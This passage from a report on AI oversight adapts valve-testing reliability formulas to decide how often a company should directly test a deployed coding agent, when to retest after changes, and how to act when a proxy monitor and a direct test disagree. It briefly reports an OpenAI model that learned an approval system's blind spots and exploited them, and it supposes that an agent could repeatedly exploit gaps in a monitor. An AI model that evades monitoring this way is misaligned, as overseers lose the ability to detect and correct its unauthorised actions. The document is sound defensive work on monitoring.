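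The company may have little evidence about λ. If it has seen no failures in two years, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit at 3/24, or 0.125 a month, which is about six times the rate in this example. If the true rate were that high, the time spent in undetected failure would also be about six times as long.

### Mistakes about coverage

If the company believes its weekly proxy has 95% coverage when the true figure is 70%, it will report that its agent spends 0.5% of the time in undetected failure, but the true share is 2.0%. The proxy's readings won't reveal the mistake, because they don't include the failures the proxy misses.

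The company's estimate of coverage, based on detecting six of eight staged causes of wear, ranged from 35% to 97%. With a direct test every six months, the share of time spent in undetected failure could therefore be anywhere from 0.4% to 4.0%.

Rausand and Lundteigen estimate a partial test's coverage by listing the ways a valve can fail, weighting each by its share of all failures, and estimating how often the test would reveal it. In their example, the test detects every valve that fails to start moving, which accounts for 32% of failures, but no leaks, which account for 20%. The weighted detection rates for all the failure modes add up to about 65%. They then multiply this by a score for how far operators can trust the test's results, here 0.89, which reduces coverage to about 58%. Both the weights and the score depend partly on expert judgement.

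The company could weight its causes of wear the same way. If half of all expected failures come from the two causes its monitor missed, coverage is 50% instead of 75%, and the time in undetected failure is 3.1% instead of 1.7%.

A mistake about coverage does more damage if the company uses the proxy to justify fewer direct tests. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that some plants add partial tests to improve safety, while others add them so they can run full tests less often. With a weekly proxy that has 70% coverage, the company could wait 19 months between direct tests and spend only about 6% of the time in undetected failure. But if coverage is really 40%, that figure would be about 11.5%. If the company keeps testing directly every six months, the figure will be no more than 6% even if the proxy detects nothing. It therefore seems wise to keep the six-month interval until the evidence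 for the proxy's coverage is much stronger than six detections out of eight.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the company repairs a failure as soon as a test reveals it. For an agent, reading the sample can take months. A team of ten needs about two months to read 100,000 turns if two people read each turn and each reading takes a minute. Adding that delay to every failure found by a direct test raises the share of time in undetected failure from 2.0% to 3.2%. Shortening the reading by one month helps as much as shortening the interval between tests by two months, because a failure goes undetected for half the interval on average before the next test.

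The formula also assumes that a direct test finds every failure, but even full valve tests miss some. According to Valve Magazine, a test that only confirms a valve can move through its full range is typically about 70% effective. *Safety*, a 2025 article on Automation.com, gives a typical range of 50–95% for valves, depending largely on how operators test their movement. *Les Probabilités Défaillance comme Indicateurs de Performance des Barrières Techniques de Sécurité* (2009) argues that only a test in real conditions could claim to be complete, and that creating those conditions for equipment such as toxic gas detectors would often cause more danger than it prevented. Operators of AI models have the same difficulty in testing for the models' most dangerous behaviours.

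A few failures that no test can find may matter a lot. Suppose the direct test misses a tenth of the failures that the proxy misses, or 3% of all failures. If only an outside audit every three years finds these, the total rises from 2.0% to about 2.9%, and they account for 1.1 percentage points of it.

People also depend on an AI model far more often than on an emergency valve. The UK's workplace safety regulator, HSE, limits equations of this kind to systems that have to act no more than about once a year, and to small probabilities of failure. A stuck valve does harm only if an emergency happens while it is stuck, but an agent over its limit does harm every day. The formula still gives the share of time spent in undetected failure, and the company should convert that into expected harm. If the agent handles 10 million turns a month, a rise from 12 to 26 unauthorised actions per 100,000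 turns adds 1,400 each month, for a total of 4,200 if the failure lasts three months before the next direct test.

Tests can cause problems of their own, even though more testing always helps according to the formula. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) warns that testing too often makes human error in the system more likely, and Rausand and Lundteigen note that partial tests put extra wear on some components. Staff who test an agent might leave a temporary permission switched on, or reuse a hidden test set so often that developers start fitting the model to it.

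#### When the failure rate rises with age

The formula assumes that a failure is equally likely in any month. Suppose instead that the failure rate starts at zero and rises steadily over the year, averaging 0.02 a month, and that the company replaces its model every year. The company can run one direct test during the year and one at the end. The best time for the earlier test is then month 8, rather than month 6 as with a constant rate, because more of the failures happen later in the year. Without a proxy, moving the test to month 8 reduces the share of time spent in undetected failure from 5.0% to 4.4%.

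Uneven spacing can also help with partial tests. In one example from *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010), spacing the same number of partial tests unevenly reduced the average probability of failure by about 10%. That reduction is useful, but much smaller than the gain from testing twice as often.

A language model's failure rate may instead jump whenever someone changes the model, its tools or its instructions, so the company also needs to time its tests around those changes.

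### Testing after a change

Suppose the company updates its agent every three months, and two thirds of failures come with the updates. It uses the weekly proxy with 70% coverage and runs four direct tests a year. If the tests fall midway between updates, the agent has an undetected failure 1.1% of the time. If the company instead tests each update just before release and holds back any that fail, the share falls to about 0.4% with the same number of tests.

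The company should test after at least these changes:

- Fine-tuning or any other change to the weights. The company should run a direct test before release. It should also recheck its probes, because fine-tuning often makes them less accurate.
- A new tool or permission. Earlier test results contain no sessions with the new tool, so the company needs to test sessions that use it, at first with a small group of customers or in a simulation.
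- A new system prompt. The company can replay the same sessions with the old and new prompts and have people read those in which the agent acts differently. Even a minor edit deserves this check, since an instruction to write less made Claude Code worse on a test that Anthropic ran only after release.
- A shift in traffic. The company can often see this coming. If its last direct test found 5 unauthorised actions per 100,000 turns in short sessions and 75 in long ones, the overall rate will pass 20 when long sessions reach about 21% of turns. It could schedule a new test for when they reach 15%.
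- A new grader. The agent hasn't changed, but the measured rate might. Before switching, the company should run both graders on the same sessions, including a sample that people have labelled.

To catch updates that its vendor doesn't announce, the company could run a small set of fixed prompts each day and treat a sudden change in the answers as a reason to test. Kellogg and colleagues recommend that when one model turns out to have a weakness, organisations check related models for it, because many models have similar training data and methods.

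#### Changes that seem less risky

Some changes to a model probably don't justify a full direct test. The best evidence comes from Duan's experiments, where quantization rarely did much damage to a probe and merging LoRA weights into an already fine-tuned model made almost no difference.

These results suggest that an operator can keep using its existing probe after quantizing a model, but they don't suggest that the model is as safe as before. A reasonable compromise is to run the fixed test set and the probe on the quantized version, and to run the next direct test early only if either result changes.

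New kinds of input can also be harmless, as most of the altered images were in Podkopaev and Ramdas's experiment. An operator who sees unusual traffic can therefore start by labelling a small sample of it.

A change that staff consider routine can still be risky. In 2025, an ordinary traffic adjustment at Anthropic made an existing bug much worse.

### When the proxy and the direct test disagree

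Before comparing the two readings, the company should check that they cover the same period and version. A good direct test from March is no reason to dismiss an alert in May. The company also needs a clear result from the direct test. If the count of violations is in the inconclusive range, it should read more turns before using this table:

| Proxy | Direct test | Likely explanation | What to do |
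|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | The property is within its limit. | Continue, and record the result as evidence about the proxy. Keep the direct-test interval unless much more evidence supports a longer one. |
| Unsafe | Safe | The proxy has raised a false alarm, has detected an early change, or has found a problem in traffic the direct test missed. | Read the sessions behind the alerts, and directly test more traffic of that kind. Change the alarm threshold only after finding a harmless cause. |
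| Unsafe | Unsafe | Safety has declined and the proxy has detected it. | Restore the last safe version or remove the permission responsible. Test the repaired version directly, and check how much warning the proxy gave. |
| Safe | Unsafe | The proxy has given false reassurance. | Act on the direct test as above, and stop relying on the proxy's safe readings. Review every decision based on them since the last good direct test. |

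If the proxy indicates that the agent is safe but the direct test doesn't, the company has a problem with its proxy as well as its agent, because the proxy can miss at least one kind of failure. Restoring the old version of the agent removes that failure for now, but the proxy would probably miss it again if it came back in the next update.

A single miss is also considerable evidence about coverage. Suppose the company was 90% sure that its proxy had 95% coverage, and thought the only other possibility was 70%. The proxy is six times as likely to miss a failure at 70% coverage (30%) as at 95% (5%), so after one miss the company should be only 60% sure of the higher figure.

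A capable agent may make the problem worse. OpenAI found that a model working on long tasks could learn an approval system's blind spots and use them to reach its goal. If the company keeps trusting a proxy with a known gap, its agent might find that gap repeatedly.

When the company suspends reliance on the proxy, it keeps the proxy running and still treats a rise in alerts as a reason to investigate, but it no longer counts a lack of alerts as evidence of safety. C in the formula is then zero, so the company would have to run direct tests every two months instead of every six to keep the time in undetected failure at 2.0%.

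Relying on direct tests while the proxy is out of use is expensive, so the company will want to restore the proxy quickly. It should first find out why the proxy missed the failure, then show that the repaired version detects staged examples of the same failure and of failures with other causes that its engineers didn't use in the repair. If other agents use the same proxy, the company should temporarily stop relying on it for them too.

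OpenAI followed part of this procedure with the long-running model it paused in 2026. It wrote new tests and rebuilt its safeguards to monitor whole sequences of actions. It also concluded that tests should match real use in the type and length of their tasks. The pause was important because the old tests had already proved inadequate for this model, and new ones take time to build.

### What developers and health systems publish about retesting

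The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI combines lighter tests with full assessments, much like partial and full valve tests. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* is voluntary and covers providers of the most advanced models. Providers that sign it agree to run the lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points based on factors such as time, computing power, user access or a model's tools. They also agree to carry out a full risk assessment before releasing a model, and again if they have reason to think their case for its safety no longer holds.

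The chapter's examples of reasons for a new assessment include further training, new tools, changed use, serious incidents and evidence that earlier tests were inaccurate. If the provider plans a change, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. These triggers closely match the ones the coding company needs, but the chapter deals with severe risks, such as help with weapons, and doesn't apply to companies that only build products on someone else's model.

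Providers must also update their report on each of their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The six-month rule doesn't guarantee a new direct test, because providers can reuse any earlier assessment that is still appropriate. A provider needs some measurement to know that a model's tendencies haven't changed.

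OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to deciding every six months whether to update these reports. OpenAI doesn't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. Unlike the EU chapter's exception, OpenAI's doesn't mention tendencies or tools, and a model could become more willing to break rules without becoming more capable. OpenAI also says it will update a report if the basis for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined, but it would first have to detect the problem.

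OpenAI promises less for lighter tests, which it "may from time to time" run at trigger points such as the release of an updated model, with no fixed interval. The framework is the public summary of a longer document, so OpenAI may have more exact rules that it hasn't published. The EU chapter requires providers to describe and justify their trigger points to the European AI Office, but the public may not see those details. According to OpenAI's November 2026 account of its safety process, the company also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. These reviews serve a different purpose from regular retesting after release.

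In the February 2026 version of its safety policy, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), says these reports give detailed information about the models' safety at the time of publication, including how capabilities, threats and safeguards fit together. The reports are useful for checking older models that are still in use. But Anthropic doesn't necessarily test its models each time it reports on them, and the policy concerns catastrophic risks, not everyday failures such as unauthorised file edits.

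For hospitals, Kellogg and colleagues recommend frequent automated screening by model graders and less frequent human review of flagged cases. They leave hospitals to define testing frequency and error thresholds as they gain experience. A hospital that follows this plan should add a random sample of unflagged cases to the human review.

Kellogg and colleagues also warn that if staff lose the ability to work without a model, a hospital may be unable to take it offline when its performance declines. They recommend that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI. The coding company similarly needs to keep an older, directly tested version of its agent, and to check that its customers can still work if it has to restrict the agent for a few weeks.
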